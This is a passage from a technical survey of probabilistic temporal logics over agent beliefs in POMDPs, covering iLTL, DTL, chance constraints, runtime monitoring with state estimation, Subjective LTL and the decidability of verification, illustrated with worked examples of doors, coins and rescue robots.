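where U is the set of unsafe states. The numbers p(s) don't have to pick out a set of states. Kwon and Agha use them for expected values, such as the expected number of jobs in a queue or the expected energy that a protocol consumes. For a robot, they could express how bad different accidents are. If hitting a person counts a hundred times as much as hitting a wall, "always 100 · b(person) + b(wall) ≤ 2" limits the expected harm at each step. Comparisons between states are linear too: "the door is more likely clear than blocked" is b(clear) − b(blocked) > 0. Even the drone's task from the previous section, to give some single location a probability of at least c, fits the logic. It is a long "or" with one inequality for each location.

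The agent can compute its belief, so it can always evaluate the atoms of iLTL, which it cannot always do for a predicate on the hidden state. But iLTL refers only to the belief at each separate step, not to how the states at different steps are connected. The Open Systems Laboratory, Kwon and Agha's research group, illustrates this with a system of 100 nodes that alternate between states a and b at every step. If 50 nodes start in each state, the formula "always, the probability of a is at least 0.5" is true, although no node stays in a for two steps in a row. If the nodes instead never changed state, the distribution would also be half and half at every step, so every iLTL formula would have the same truth value in both systems. The PCTL formula P≥0.5 [always a] distinguishes them because it is true when the nodes never change state and false when they alternate.

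It is easy to overlook this when reading a formula. Wang and colleagues give the following example of a safety constraint, with S₁ an unsafe set and S₂ a goal:

eventually always (b(S₁) < 0.1) ∨ eventually always (b(S₂) > 0.8)

They explain the formula as limiting the probability of eventually staying in S₁ forever to 0.1 and requiring a probability above 0.8 of eventually staying in S₂ forever. The formula is weaker than that, because it joins the two parts with "or", and because a belief in S₂ above 0.8 at every step does not mean that the state stays in S₂ with that probability, as the alternating nodes show. "Eventually always" is also not a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, because however long the belief in S₁ has been high, it might still fall below 0.1 and stay there. Limiting the danger at all times requires "always b(S₁) < 0.1".

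Xuan and Wang use only the co-safe part of the logic. A formula is co-safe if every path that satisfies it does so after finitely many steps, whatever happens next. Their syntax ensures this by allowing "next", "until" and "eventually" but not "always", and by allowing "not" only directly in front of an atom. This suits tasks that the agent can finish. It can also include safety along the way, as in

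b(U) ≤ 0.05 until b(goal) ≥ 0.9

which caps the danger at every step until the agent is confident that it has arrived. A permanent cap is not co-safe, but its violation is. "Always b(U) ≤ 0.05" fails exactly when "eventually b(U) > 0.05" holds, so one can make the cap as likely as possible to hold by making this co-safe formula as unlikely as possible. Methods for finding such policies belong to the later section on checking all possible runs.

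### Distribution Temporal Logic: the state and the belief

A requirement may concern both the world and what the agent knows. Jones and colleagues give the example of measuring a system until the variance of the estimate is small enough, while keeping the probability of a failure low. Distribution Temporal Logic, or DTL, has atoms for both parts. The syntax of its co-safe form is

φ ::= A | ¬A | f | ¬f | φ ∨ φ | φ ∧ φ | φ U φ | X φ | F φ

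Here A is a set of hidden states, and f is any function that turns a belief into a number. The formula is true or false of a sequence of pairs (s₀, b₀), (s₁, b₁) and so on, each consisting of the hidden state and the belief at one step. The state predicate A holds if the current state is in A. The belief predicate f holds if f(b) is below zero. For example, with H(b) for the entropy of the belief,

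¬Fail until H(b) − 0.8 < 0

requires the system to stay out of its failure states until the entropy of the belief is below 0.8 bits.

After a run, the agent can use its records to determine whether each belief predicate was true, but not whether the state predicates were. Jones and colleagues therefore assign the formula a probability, which is the total probability of the hidden state sequences that would make it true, given the recorded actions, observations and beliefs. The next section explains how a monitor computes this probability.

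Their rule for the three coins, which the previous section introduced, shows how the two kinds of atom work together. The hidden state has two components: the coin that is really in use, and the agent's decision, which is either "still observing" or one of the three coins. Let Cᵢ be the set of states in which the agent has chosen coin i, whichever coin is really in use. The rule is then:

if H(b) < h, then for each coin i: if b(j) < b(i) for every other coin j, then next Cᵢ

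The entropy limit and the comparisons are belief predicates, and Cᵢ is a state predicate. On its own, this formula applies only to the first step of a run, when the entropy is still above the limit, so the formula is trivially true. The formula "still observing until (H(b) < h and the rule holds)" requires the agent to wait and then decide.

Jones and colleagues' argument that POCTL* can't express an entropy limit is sound. Entropy is not a linear function of the agent's belief. It is 0 when the agent is certain of either of two coins and 1 bit when the agent considers them equally likely, whereas a linear function that is 0 in the first two cases would also be 0 in the third. Combining P formulas with "and", "or" and "not" doesn't help, because it only produces regions with flat sides, and for three coins the boundary of an entropy limit is curved. An entropy limit also differs from a threshold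 on the probability of the most likely coin. That probability is 0.8 in both (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), but the entropies of these beliefs are 0.72 and 0.92 bits, so only the first is within a limit of 0.8 bits.

POCTL* can express the entropy requirement when there are only two coins, because an entropy below 0.8 bits then means that one of the coins has a probability above 0.757. With three or more coins, linear inequalities can approximate the curved boundary as closely as desired, but the formula becomes longer.

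Their argument about the most likely coin has a gap. It considers only formulas about the hidden coin, which indeed can't compare b(1) with b(3). But POCTL* formulas can mention observations too. For the three coins, the probability of heads on the next flip is

0.25 · b(1) + 0.5 · b(2) + 0.75 · b(3)

which is above 0.5 exactly when b(3) is greater than b(1). So P>0.5 (X{heads} true) does compare the first coin with the third. A similar formula compares the first with the second: P>0.75 (coin 1 ∨ X{heads} true) holds exactly when b(1) is greater than b(2). But these formulas work only because the numbers happen to cancel. If the second coin landed heads with probability 0.6, neither would make the right comparison any more. In DTL the comparison is a single atom that is correct for any coins, and because it is linear, iLTL has it as well.

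The entropy limit is therefore the only part of the rule that needs nonlinear atoms. Wang and colleagues' version of iLTL can express it because it allows any function of the belief as an atom. DTL differs from that version in that its formulas can also refer to the hidden state.

Co-safe DTL has no "always", so it cannot state a permanent safety requirement. Ahmadi, Singletary and colleagues (2020), in *Barrier Functions for Multiagent-POMDPs with DTL Specifications*, add the operator and call the result linear distribution temporal logic, or LDTL. The rest of the syntax and the semantics stay the same. A cap on belief becomes

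always ¬(0.05 − b(U))

A belief predicate holds only when its function is strictly below zero, so the requirement that b(U) be at most 0.05 is written as the negation of the predicate with function 0.05 − b(U). That predicate holds when b(U) is above 0.05.

LDTL also allows the formula "always ¬U", which requires the hidden state itself to stay out of U. Either formula can hold while the other fails, because an agent can be in U while its belief in U is only 0.01, or outside U while its belief in U is 0.3. A shield has access only to the belief, so Ahmadi and colleagues replace a state predicate with the condition that the belief in it equals one. Under that reading, "always ¬U" forbids any belief that gives U a positive probability.

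### Continuous positions

A robot's position is usually a point x in continuous space, so the belief is a probability density rather than a list of probabilities b(s). The usual simplification is to assume that the belief is Gaussian, so its mean μ and covariance matrix Σ determine it completely. The mean is the best estimate of the position, and the covariance describes the size and direction of the uncertainty.

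*Control in Belief Space with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Vasile, Leahy and colleagues, 2016) introduces Gaussian distribution temporal logic for this setting. Its example task is to go to region A and reduce the variance of the position estimate below 0.1 m². The variance requirement is a belief predicate on the covariance. *Control with probabilistic signal temporal logic* (Yoo and Belta, 2015) extends signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for quantities that vary continuously, with probabilities so that it can describe tasks over continuous beliefs. The atoms of signal temporal logic are inequalities on those quantities, and its temporal operators have time intervals, such as "always between 0 and 10 seconds".

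The typical atom in a probabilistic signal logic is a chance constraint. It requires an inequality on the position to hold with at least a given probability:

Pr(aᵀx ≤ c) ≥ 1 − δ

The vector a and the number c describe a flat boundary such as a wall, and aᵀx measures how far the robot is in the direction of that wall. If x is Gaussian, then aᵀx is an ordinary one-dimensional Gaussian variable with mean aᵀμ and variance aᵀΣa. The chance constraint is therefore equivalent to

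aᵀμ + z · √(aᵀΣa) ≤ c

where z is the number that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability 1 − δ. For δ = 0.05, z is 1.645. The probability has disappeared, leaving a condition on the mean and covariance alone: the estimated position must keep a margin of z standard deviations from the wall.

For example, let a wall stand 10 metres along a corridor, with the robot's estimated position at 9 metres. With a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the left-hand side is 9 + 1.645 × 0.5 = 9.82, so the robot meets the constraint. With a standard deviation of 0.7 metres it is 10.15, and the robot must either back away or find out more precisely where it is. A safety formula for a ten-second trip along the corridor is

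always between 0 and 10 seconds, Pr(x ≤ 10) ≥ 0.95

Like a cap on b(U), this limits the risk at each moment and not over the whole trip.

Vasile and colleagues limit the variance to 0.1 m², a standard deviation of 0.32 metres, which reduces the necessary margin to 0.52 metres. But a limit on variance alone does not keep the robot safe, because the variance can be low even when the robot's estimated position is too close to the wall.

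To stay inside a room with four straight walls, a robot must satisfy four inequalities at once. By the union bound, the total risk is at most δ if the risk of violating each inequality is at most δ/4. To stay outside a rectangular obstacle, the robot only has to be beyond one of the four sides, so one chance constraint with risk δ is enough. Both conditions are stricter than necessary. No margin reduces the risk to exactly zero, because a Gaussian gives a positive probability to every region, however far away.

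The Gaussian assumption can fail badly. Suppose two doorways look the same, and the robot is equally likely to be very close to the 2-metre or the 8-metre mark. The mean is 5 metres and the standard deviation is 3 metres. A Gaussian with these values gives a probability of 0.26 that the robot is at an obstacle between 4 and 6 metres, where it certainly isn't. It gives a probability of only 0.016 that the robot is at a hole between 7.9 and 8.1 metres, when the actual probability is nearly one half. Xuan and Wang point out that earlier work on control with DTL covers only linear systems with Gaussian beliefs, and they chose general POMDPs because beliefs there don't reduce to a mean and a covariance.

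### Beliefs about other agents

All the logics so far concern one agent's belief about the state of the world. When several agents act together, their safety may also depend on what they believe about one another. For example, a passenger who trusts a self-driving car too much may stop watching the road.

*Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) extends PCTL to PRTL (probabilistic rational temporal logic) by adding operators for an agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and capabilities. The paper defines several kinds of trust in terms of beliefs. Competence trust is one agent's belief that another is able to do a task, and disposition trust is its belief that the other is willing to. A safety requirement could then state that a passenger never hands over control to a car unless their competence trust in it is at least 0.95.

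The formulas refer to a game in which each agent also has a mental state, made up of its goals and an intention. In an example from Huang and colleagues, Alice has 10 dollars and can invest them with Bob, who has 5. Bob turns the 15 dollars into 40 and then either shares, so that each has 20, or keeps everything. If Alice cares only about her average payoff, she should invest when she believes the probability that Bob will share is above one half. She can't get that probability from the rules of the game, because it depends on Bob's intentions. Huang and colleagues therefore give each agent "preference functions", probability distributions that represent its subjective view of the others' goals and intentions. Two agents with the same observations can therefore hold different beliefs.

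An agent's belief also depends on how much it remembers. *Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic* (2015) studies a Markov chain with several observers and derives different systems from it depending on what the observers remember. One kind of observer knows only the time and its current observation. At the door, such an agent would believe "clear" with probability 0.973 after any "clear" reading, even if the previous reading was also "clear". An agent that remembered both readings would believe it with probability 0.997. All the POMDP logics described above assume an agent that remembers everything.

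### The logics compared

| Logic | Atoms | What the probability ranges over | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCTL for POMDPs (Norman and colleagues) | Observations | Runs under a policy that uses only actions and observations | Dangers with no observation of their own; the belief during the run |
| POCTL* | Labels of hidden states; observations attached to "next" | Runs of a hidden Markov model, starting from a belief | Entropy; comparisons of two hypotheses that work in any model; an inner P evaluated at the agent's later beliefs |
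| iLTL with linear atoms | Linear inequalities on the belief | Belief paths | Exact entropy limits with three or more states; whether the hidden state stays in a set from one step to the next |
| Co-safe DTL | Sets of hidden states; any function of the belief | Hidden state sequences, given the record of one run | "Always" |
| LDTL | The same as co-safe DTL | The same as co-safe DTL | An explicit operator P for the probability of future events |
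| Gaussian and signal logics | Conditions on the mean and covariance; chance constraints | Positions, within each chance constraint | Beliefs with several separate peaks, if the atoms assume a Gaussian |
| PRTL | State labels, with operators for beliefs, goals, intentions and trust | Runs of a game, and the other agents' mental states | A checking algorithm for the whole logic, since the general problem is undecidable |

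## How is a formula checked on a single run?

After a run, the agent has a record of its actions and observations but not of the states it passed through. Monitoring uses this record and a model of the system to work out the probability that the hidden run satisfied a formula. Model checking covers every run the system could produce. Jones and colleagues rank it as harder than monitoring, and synthesis as harder still.

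*Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) gives the example of a car whose sensor recognises dry road but reads "icy" both on ice and when the car has left the road. After the readings dry, icy, icy, the car is off the road with probability 13/22, or about 0.59. The ordinary belief update computes this probability quickly for a given sequence of readings, but deciding whether any sequence up to a given length would raise the risk above a threshold is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

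*Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) defines a monitor that doesn't use probabilities. Its verdict is "true" if every run compatible with the observations satisfies the formula, "false" if none does, and "?" otherwise. With a noisy sensor, such as the one at the door, the verdict can stay at "?" for ever. DTL monitoring replaces the "?" with a probability.

### Adding up the hidden runs

The row of four cells from the first section is small enough to work through by hand. The third cell is the goal, and the agent starts in one of the other three with equal probability. It moves east twice and sees no goal either time. Suppose that the second cell has a slippery floor, and the requirement is

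¬(cell 2) until b(cell 4) > 0.7

The agent has to stay off the slippery floor until it is fairly sure that it is in the fourth cell.

The algorithm from Jones and colleagues first uses the belief predicates to divide the set of all beliefs into regions. Each predicate has the same truth value throughout a region and changes value only at a boundary, here b(cell 4) = 0.7. The rule for the three coins produces six regions, because any of the coins can be the most likely one and the entropy can be above or below its limit. The algorithm then replaces each belief in the record with the region that contains it. The agent's belief in cell 4 was 0.333, 0.450 and then 0.736, so the predicate was false for the first two beliefs and true for the third.

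The algorithm next runs a feasibility test. It translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads one step at a time and ends in an accepting state if the formula holds. Because the hidden states are unknown, the test replaces each state predicate with a weaker condition, that the belief gives positive probability to the set of states satisfying it. "Not in cell 2" must become "some other cell has positive probability". Negating "cell 2 has positive probability" instead would require certainty that the agent is elsewhere, and the test would wrongly reject this record.

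If the automaton rejects the sequence, the formula has probability zero and the algorithm stops. A formula can pass this check and still have probability zero. For example, "in cell 2, and next in cell 4" passes because each cell has positive probability at the right time, but the formula has probability zero because no single move leads from cell 2 to cell 4.

If the record passes, the algorithm lists every hidden run that fits it. The weight of a run s₀, s₁, …, sₜ is

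b₀(s₀) · T(s₀, a₀, s₁) · Z(o₁ | a₀, s₁) · … · T(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, sₜ) · Z(oₜ | aₜ₋₁, sₜ)

Dividing by the sum of all the weights gives the probability of the run given the whole record. In this example, six runs fit.

| Cells occupied | Weight | Probability given the record | Satisfies the formula? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.0033 | 0.009 | yes |
| 1, 1, 2 | 0.03 | 0.082 | yes |
| 1, 2, 1 | 0.03 | 0.082 | no |
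| 2, 1, 1 | 0.0033 | 0.009 | no |
| 2, 1, 2 | 0.03 | 0.082 | no |
| 4, 4, 4 | 0.27 | 0.736 | yes |

The run 1, 1, 2 satisfies the formula because the agent reaches the slippery floor only at the last step, when the belief predicate already holds. The monitor returns 0.827, the sum of the probabilities of the accepted runs.

The agent's beliefs at each step are not enough to compute this number. After the first move, the agent gave cell 2 a probability of 0.45, but the second observation lowers that probability in retrospect to 0.082. Using later observations to revise the estimate of an earlier state is called smoothing. Treating the original beliefs as independent would give (1 − 0.333) × (1 − 0.45), or 0.367, which is less than half the correct answer.

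### Avoiding the list

A system with |S| states can have up to |S|ᵗ⁺¹ hidden runs over t steps. The rescue robot example from the second section has 64 states, so the limit for 16 steps is about 5 × 10³⁰ runs. The actual number is far smaller because the rooms' safety never changes, the robot's movements are certain, and survivors move only if the robot carries them. The runs therefore differ only in their initial state and in which attempts to pick someone up failed. This reduction doesn't apply to a system whose hidden state changes at random at every step.

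The list is unnecessary, however. Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues (2011), in *Runtime Verification with State Estimation*, had already published a method for hidden Markov models that avoids it. For each pair of a hidden state s and an automaton state q, the monitor stores α(s, q), the total weight of all runs so far that end in that pair. After action a and observation o, the new values are

α′(s′, q′) = Z(o | a, s′) · Σ T(s, a, s′) · α(s, q)

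where the sum covers the pairs (s, q) from which the automaton moves to q′. At the end, the monitor divides the weight in accepting states by the total. This also works for DTL, because the record fixes the truth of every belief predicate and the automaton needs only the hidden state in addition. The formula for the row of cells needs an automaton with three states (waiting, satisfied and violated), so twelve numbers are enough for a run of any length.

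Stoller and colleagues designed the method for logs with missing entries. Where an event is missing, the monitor sums over the possible events, weighted by their probabilities. Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi (2026), in *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions*, distinguish between asking what state the system is in now, given such a gap, and asking which complete sequence of events took place. Their example is a Mars rover that receives a command every 30 minutes. If two commands in a row are lost, the rover may be stopped now but have been driving at full speed half an hour ago. A monitor for "never at full speed" must therefore track the history as well as the current state.

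The calculation is harder if the model contains choices without known probabilities. In *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021) consider an aircraft on final approach while a maintenance vehicle may or may not cross the runway. They estimate the risk in the current state, assuming the worst about the vehicle's choices. Each way of making those choices leads to a different belief, and in some models with 2n + 1 states the monitor has to track 2ⁿ beliefs. To avoid tracking them, they make a copy of the model for each step of the record and send every run that contradicts the record back to the start. The risk is then the highest probability of reaching danger in the new model, which can be computed in polynomial time.

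### The rescue robot

Jones and colleagues tested their monitor on the rescue robot in simulation, running 250 trials of 16 steps for each of two strategies. The robot's sensor detects a survivor with probability 0.9 and a safe room with probability 0.8, with a false alarm rate of 0.1 for both. An attempt to pick someone up fails with probability 0.4. Under time-sharing, the robot changes rooms after every six observations. Under the entropy rule, it changes rooms when its uncertainty about the current room's safety and its uncertainty about survivors there have both fallen below 0.3 bits.

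The formula is φ₁ until φ₂, where φ₁ requires the robot to move any survivor it believes to be in danger. The second part, φ₂, requires all survivors to be in safe rooms and the entropy of each estimate to be below 0.375 bits. For a yes-or-no question, an entropy of 0.375 bits corresponds to being about 93% sure of the answer.

| Strategy | Mean probability of the formula | Trials with all survivors safe at step 16 | Mean final entropy |
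|---|---|---|---|
| Time-sharing | 0.855 | 0.860 | 0.366 bits |
| Entropy rule | 0.992 | 0.916 | 0.338 bits |

If the model is correct, the mean probability over many trials should match the share of trials in which the formula was true. The mean is close to the success rate for time-sharing but 0.076 higher for the entropy rule, a gap of more than four times the standard error expected from 250 trials.

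With a mean probability of 0.992, the formula can have had a probability of one half or less in at most four trials. But 21 trials ended with a survivor in danger, so in at least 17 of those the monitor assigned the formula a probability above one half.

Timing could plausibly explain why the mean is higher than the success rate. An "until" formula stays satisfied once φ₂ has held, whereas the success rate depends on where the survivors are at step 16. After φ₂ holds but before step 16, a false alarm could lead the robot to carry someone out of a safe room. The computed probabilities could also be too high. The entropy limit in the formula cannot explain the gap, because it makes the formula harder to satisfy than the success criterion and on its own would push the mean below the success rate. Jones and colleagues do not discuss the gap. They describe the means as relatively close to the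 success rates, and take this as a sign that the probability is a suitable measure of performance.

Stoller and colleagues used a test that could distinguish between these explanations. They grouped simulated rover logs by the probability their monitor had calculated, then checked what share of each group had satisfied the formula. The share differed from the calculated probability by 0.02 on average, although 47% of the events were missing. When they ignored the gaps and checked the formula on the remaining events, the average difference was 0.31. The same test would be easy to run on the rescue trials, because the hidden states are available in a simulator. If the formula turned out to hold in about 99% of the trials, the monitor would be right, and the formula would be a poor measure of whether people were rescued.

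### Subjective LTL: fusing evidence over time

DTL monitoring needs transition and observation probabilities. Herd, Kelly and Stolle (2026), in *Temporal Monitoring of Agent Beliefs Under Uncertainty with Subjective LTL*, propose a logic whose atoms can come from counts of evidence instead. Each atom is an "opinion" about a statement such as "the situation is safe". It consists of three numbers that add up to one: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. "Belief" here means the support for a single statement, not a distribution over hidden states. With r observations for the statement and s against it, the opinion is

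belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The 2 is the usual choice for a constant that determines how fast uncertainty shrinks. One observation on each side gives (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), and a hundred on each side give (0.495, 0.495, 0.01). A single probability would be 0.5 in both cases and would not show the difference in uncertainty. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to a detector that found 2,334 traffic cones and missed 106, which gives (0.956, 0.043, 0.001). The paper then adds some uncertainty by hand, because the counts do not reflect the quality of the test data.

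In Subjective LTL, "not" swaps belief and disbelief. "Always" and "eventually" both combine the opinions from successive steps with a fusion operator, which the user chooses. The usual operator for independent evidence is cumulative fusion. For two opinions with beliefs b₁ and b₂ and uncertainties u₁ and u₂, *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) gives the result as

belief = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂), uncertainty = u₁u₂ / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂)

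This amounts to adding up the counts, and *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs* (2007) notes that it is equivalent to a Bayesian update.

Fusion stops as soon as the fused opinion crosses a threshold that decides the formula. An "eventually" formula succeeds once belief is high enough. An "always" formula fails once the opinion meets a condition for refutation, which could be high disbelief, a large enough margin of disbelief over belief, or a low expected probability. In their examples, Herd and colleagues use a belief of at least 0.8 for success and a belief below 0.8 for refutation. If the record ends before the formula is decided, "eventually" gets an opinion of complete disbelief and "always" gets one of complete uncertainty.

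As a small case, suppose that 38 camera frames support "safe" and then two contradict it. The two opinions are (0.95, 0, 0.05) and (0, 0.5, 0.5). The formulas in van der Heijden, Kopp and Kargl (2018), in *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic*, give these results:

| Fusion operator | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | "Always safe", threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | 0.905 | 0.048 | 0.048 | not refuted |
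| Constraint | 0.905 | 0.048 | 0.048 | not refuted |
| Consensus and compromise | 0.475 | 0.025 | 0.5 | refuted |

Consensus and compromise fusion turns conflict between the opinions into uncertainty, so belief falls even though disbelief stays close to zero. If the threshold were on disbelief instead, none of the three operators would refute the formula.

Herd and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated trace of 80 steps, in which a short disturbance interrupted a long safe period. "Always safe" held under cumulative and constraint fusion but failed under consensus-and-compromise fusion. In their other trace, evidence for an obstacle builds up and then fades. "Eventually obstacle" succeeded under all three operators, earliest under constraint fusion and latest under cumulative fusion, at step 55. They regard the choice of operator as part of the specification, since each operator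 corresponds to a different question about the evidence. Both traces are synthetic, and Herd and colleagues leave tests on real systems for future work. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of operator affects the result, but not which operator would give the right warnings in a car.

Some fusion operators also give different results depending on which opinions one combines first. For the opinions (0.95, 0, 0.05), (0.9, 0, 0.1) and (0, 0.5, 0.5), in that order, consensus and compromise fusion gives a belief of 0.50 if one starts with the first two and 0.92 if one starts with the last two. In Subjective LTL, the running total that triggers refutation starts from the beginning of the record, but the definition of "always" combines opinions from the end backwards. With this operator, the monitor can therefore refute a formula to which the definition assigns a belief of 0.92.

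Cumulative fusion also gives "always" a weaker meaning than it has in DTL. If the two contradictory frames were right and the car was in danger, "always safe" is false in LTL, however many safe frames there were. In DTL, the probability of "always safe" can never exceed the probability that the worst moment was safe. Under cumulative fusion, however, enough good evidence from other moments outweighs the danger. Consecutive camera frames make this worse because they are rarely independent, so the uncertainty shrinks too quickly. For each safety violation, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues use a different update rule, which immediately moves some of the existing belief to disbelief.

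## How is a formula checked against everything that might happen?

A monitor produces a result after a run ends. Guaranteeing in advance that the probability of a crash is at most 0.05 requires considering every run the system could produce and, for verification, every policy too. If the requirement has a deadline, a recursion over beliefs solves this problem exactly. Without a deadline, no algorithm solves it in general, and the available tools return bounds, or policies without proof that they are optimal.

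### Working backwards from a deadline

Let U be a set of states, and let Vₖ(b) be the highest probability, over all policies, that an agent with belief b reaches U within k steps. Assume that a run that enters U stays there, which doesn't affect the probability of getting in. With no steps left,

V₀(b) = b(U)

and with k steps left,

Vₖ(b) = maxₐ Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) · Vₖ₋₁(bₐₒ)

where bₐₒ is the belief after action a and observation o. The formula averages over the observations that could follow each action, then takes the action with the highest average.

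In the door example, let U be the crashed state. With one step left, only going can cause a crash, so V₁(b) = b(blocked), which is 0.2 at the start. With two steps left, going at once gives 0.2 and stopping gives 0. Looking first also gives 0.2, because the belief in "blocked" still averages 0.2 after a look. So V₂ is 0.2, and it is false that every policy keeps the risk of a crash at or below 0.05. Taking the minimum over actions instead of the maximum gives the lowest achievable risk, which is 0 because the agent can stop.

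Looking does not change the worst case here, because the worst policy goes through the door whatever the reading. Observations matter when the best action depends on the state. Suppose the agent has to decide correctly, by going through a clear door or stopping at a blocked one, and let U now be the set of these two outcomes. With one step left, the agent should choose the more likely answer, so V₁ is the larger of b(clear) and b(blocked), or 0.8. With two steps left, it can look first. After a "clear" reading it goes and is right with probability 0.973, and after a "blocked" reading it stops and is right with probability 0.692. The two readings have probabilities 0.74 and 0.26, so the agent is right with probability 0.9 overall. A third step raises this to 0.954, because the agent can look again after a "blocked" reading.

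The same example shows the shape of the value function. For any fixed plan, the probability of success is linear in the belief, as with PCTL formulas. With two steps left, going at once succeeds with probability b(clear), stopping at once with probability b(blocked), and looking and then following the reading with probability 0.9 at every belief. No other plan does better than all three, so

V₂(b) = max(b(clear), b(blocked), 0.9)

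The graph consists of three straight pieces. Stopping is best when b(clear) is below 0.1, going is best when it is above 0.9, and looking is best in between. With any deadline there are finitely many plans, so the highest probability is piecewise linear and convex, meaning that the graph between any two of its points never rises above the straight line joining them. Planners store each piece as an "alpha vector", which lists the corresponding plan's probability of success from each hidden state.

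Checking a formula is difficult because the number of plans grows so quickly with the number of steps. At the door, a plan is to go, to stop, or to look and then follow one shorter plan for each reading. That gives 3 plans for one step, 11 for two, 123 for three, 15,131 for four and about 229 million for five. A planner can discard most of these because they are never the best, but in general the number of useful plans can grow quickly too. Working forwards from the initial belief avoids listing plans, but there can be up to (|A| · |O|)ᵏ histories of k steps, for |A| actions and |O| observations. The target-seeking drone in Xuan and Wang's example has five actions and five possible readings, so ten steps allow up to 25¹⁰, or about 10¹⁴, histories. The door is unusually easy because k looks can produce 2ᵏ sequences of readings but only k + 1 different beliefs.

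### Policies that see too much

Standard tools can check the underlying MDP, in which the agent sees its state, even when it has millions of states. But this check ignores the observations, so the maximum covers policies that no real agent could carry out. At the door, an agent that sees the state can always decide correctly, whereas a real agent with two steps can do so with probability at most 0.9.

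Bork, Junges and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs*, give the relation between the two models as a pair of inequalities. If V(s) is the best probability for an agent that knows it starts in s, and M(s) is the best probability in the underlying MDP, then

V(b) ≤ Σₛ b(s) · V(s) ≤ Σₛ b(s) · M(s)

The middle expression is what the agent could achieve if it were told the state once, at the start, and the right-hand one is what it could achieve if it were told the state at every step.

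If a policy that sees the full state can't push the risk of a crash above λ, no policy that relies on observations can, so the safety requirement holds. If it can exceed λ, this bound doesn't settle whether the requirement holds. When the target is a goal, the bound can only show that no policy can reach it with the required probability. For Refuel, a benchmark with 208 states that Bork and colleagues used, the MDP gives an upper bound of 0.98 on the probability of reaching the target, while the best policy that relies on observations achieves 0.67.

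### Without a deadline

Many safety requirements have no natural deadline. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, proved that without a deadline, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. The same holds for avoiding a set of states. They adapted a known result about probabilistic finite automata, machines that read a string of letters and change state at random. Such a machine is a POMDP whose actions are the letters and whose observations carry no information, so a policy is just a string chosen in advance. No algorithm can decide whether the machine accepts some string with a probability above the threshold, so none can decide the more general question for POMDPs.

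An algorithm could use the recursion to compute Vₖ for larger and larger k, stopping once Vₖ exceeds λ. Because Vₖ rises towards the best probability with no deadline, the search will eventually stop if that probability exceeds λ. Otherwise it goes on for ever, and there is no general rule for when to give up. For a safety requirement that must hold under every policy, a computer with unlimited time will therefore find any violation but may never be able to confirm that there is none.

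Accepting an approximate answer doesn't help in general. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) extends the undecidability result to approximation whenever later events count as much as earlier ones. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, 2013) recounts a related result for probabilistic automata. Even when an automaton is guaranteed either to accept some string with probability at least 0.99 or to accept every string with probability at most 0.01, no algorithm can always tell which is the case.

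Many planners make approximation possible by discounting, which multiplies an event's weight by a factor such as 0.99 for every step before it happens. Events far enough in the future then hardly affect the result. But with that factor, a crash at step 100 would count as only 0.37 of a crash, so Bork and colleagues consider discounting inadequate for some safety analyses.

Algorithms do exist for some questions about probability zero and one. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2009) identified which questions these are in *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes*, partly from earlier results. The table shows how hard it is to decide whether some policy satisfies each formula with the given probability.

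| Formula | Probability one | Probability above zero | Probability at least λ, with 0 < λ < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| always not U | exponential time | exponential time | undecidable |
| eventually goal | exponential time | easy: find a path in a graph | undecidable |
| always eventually goal | exponential time | undecidable | undecidable |
| eventually always goal | undecidable | exponential time | undecidable |

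"Exponential time" here means EXPTIME-complete. An algorithm exists, but its worst-case running time must grow exponentially with the size of the model. For the first three formulas, whether a policy can succeed with probability one depends only on the belief support, the set of states with nonzero probability under the current belief. That makes the problem finite, but n states can have up to 2ⁿ − 1 belief supports, about a million for 20 states and a trillion for 40. The policy may also need an exponential amount of memory.

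The undecidable entries in the two middle columns rely on policies with infinite memory. Chatterjee and colleagues proved in 2013 that if the policy may use only finite memory, as any real controller must, all of these questions and the corresponding ones for every LTL formula can be solved in exponential time. Memory of size 2^(3·d·|S|) is always enough, where d is the number of priority levels needed to encode the formula. The last column stays undecidable even with finite memory.

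"Probability one" and "as close to one as desired" are different requirements. At the door with no deadline, the agent can keep looking until one answer has a probability of 0.999, or any other level below one, so it can make the probability of a correct decision as close to one as desired. But it can't reach exactly one, because every finite series of readings leaves some doubt, and an agent that never decides also fails. Whether a POMDP allows a goal to be reached with probability arbitrarily close to one is undecidable, even though the problem is decidable for probability exactly one.

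The two coincide if the agent sometimes learns the true state with certainty. *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) studies models in which every visit to a state has some chance of producing a signal that identifies that state with certainty. One example is a robot that occasionally gets a perfect position fix and can recognise it as such. The paper shows that, for these models, an algorithm can approximate the best probability of satisfying any LTL formula to any chosen precision in exponential time. If looking at the door sometimes revealed its state with certainty, the agent could wait until that happened. The class excludes robots whose every reading could be wrong.

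### Bounds from above and below

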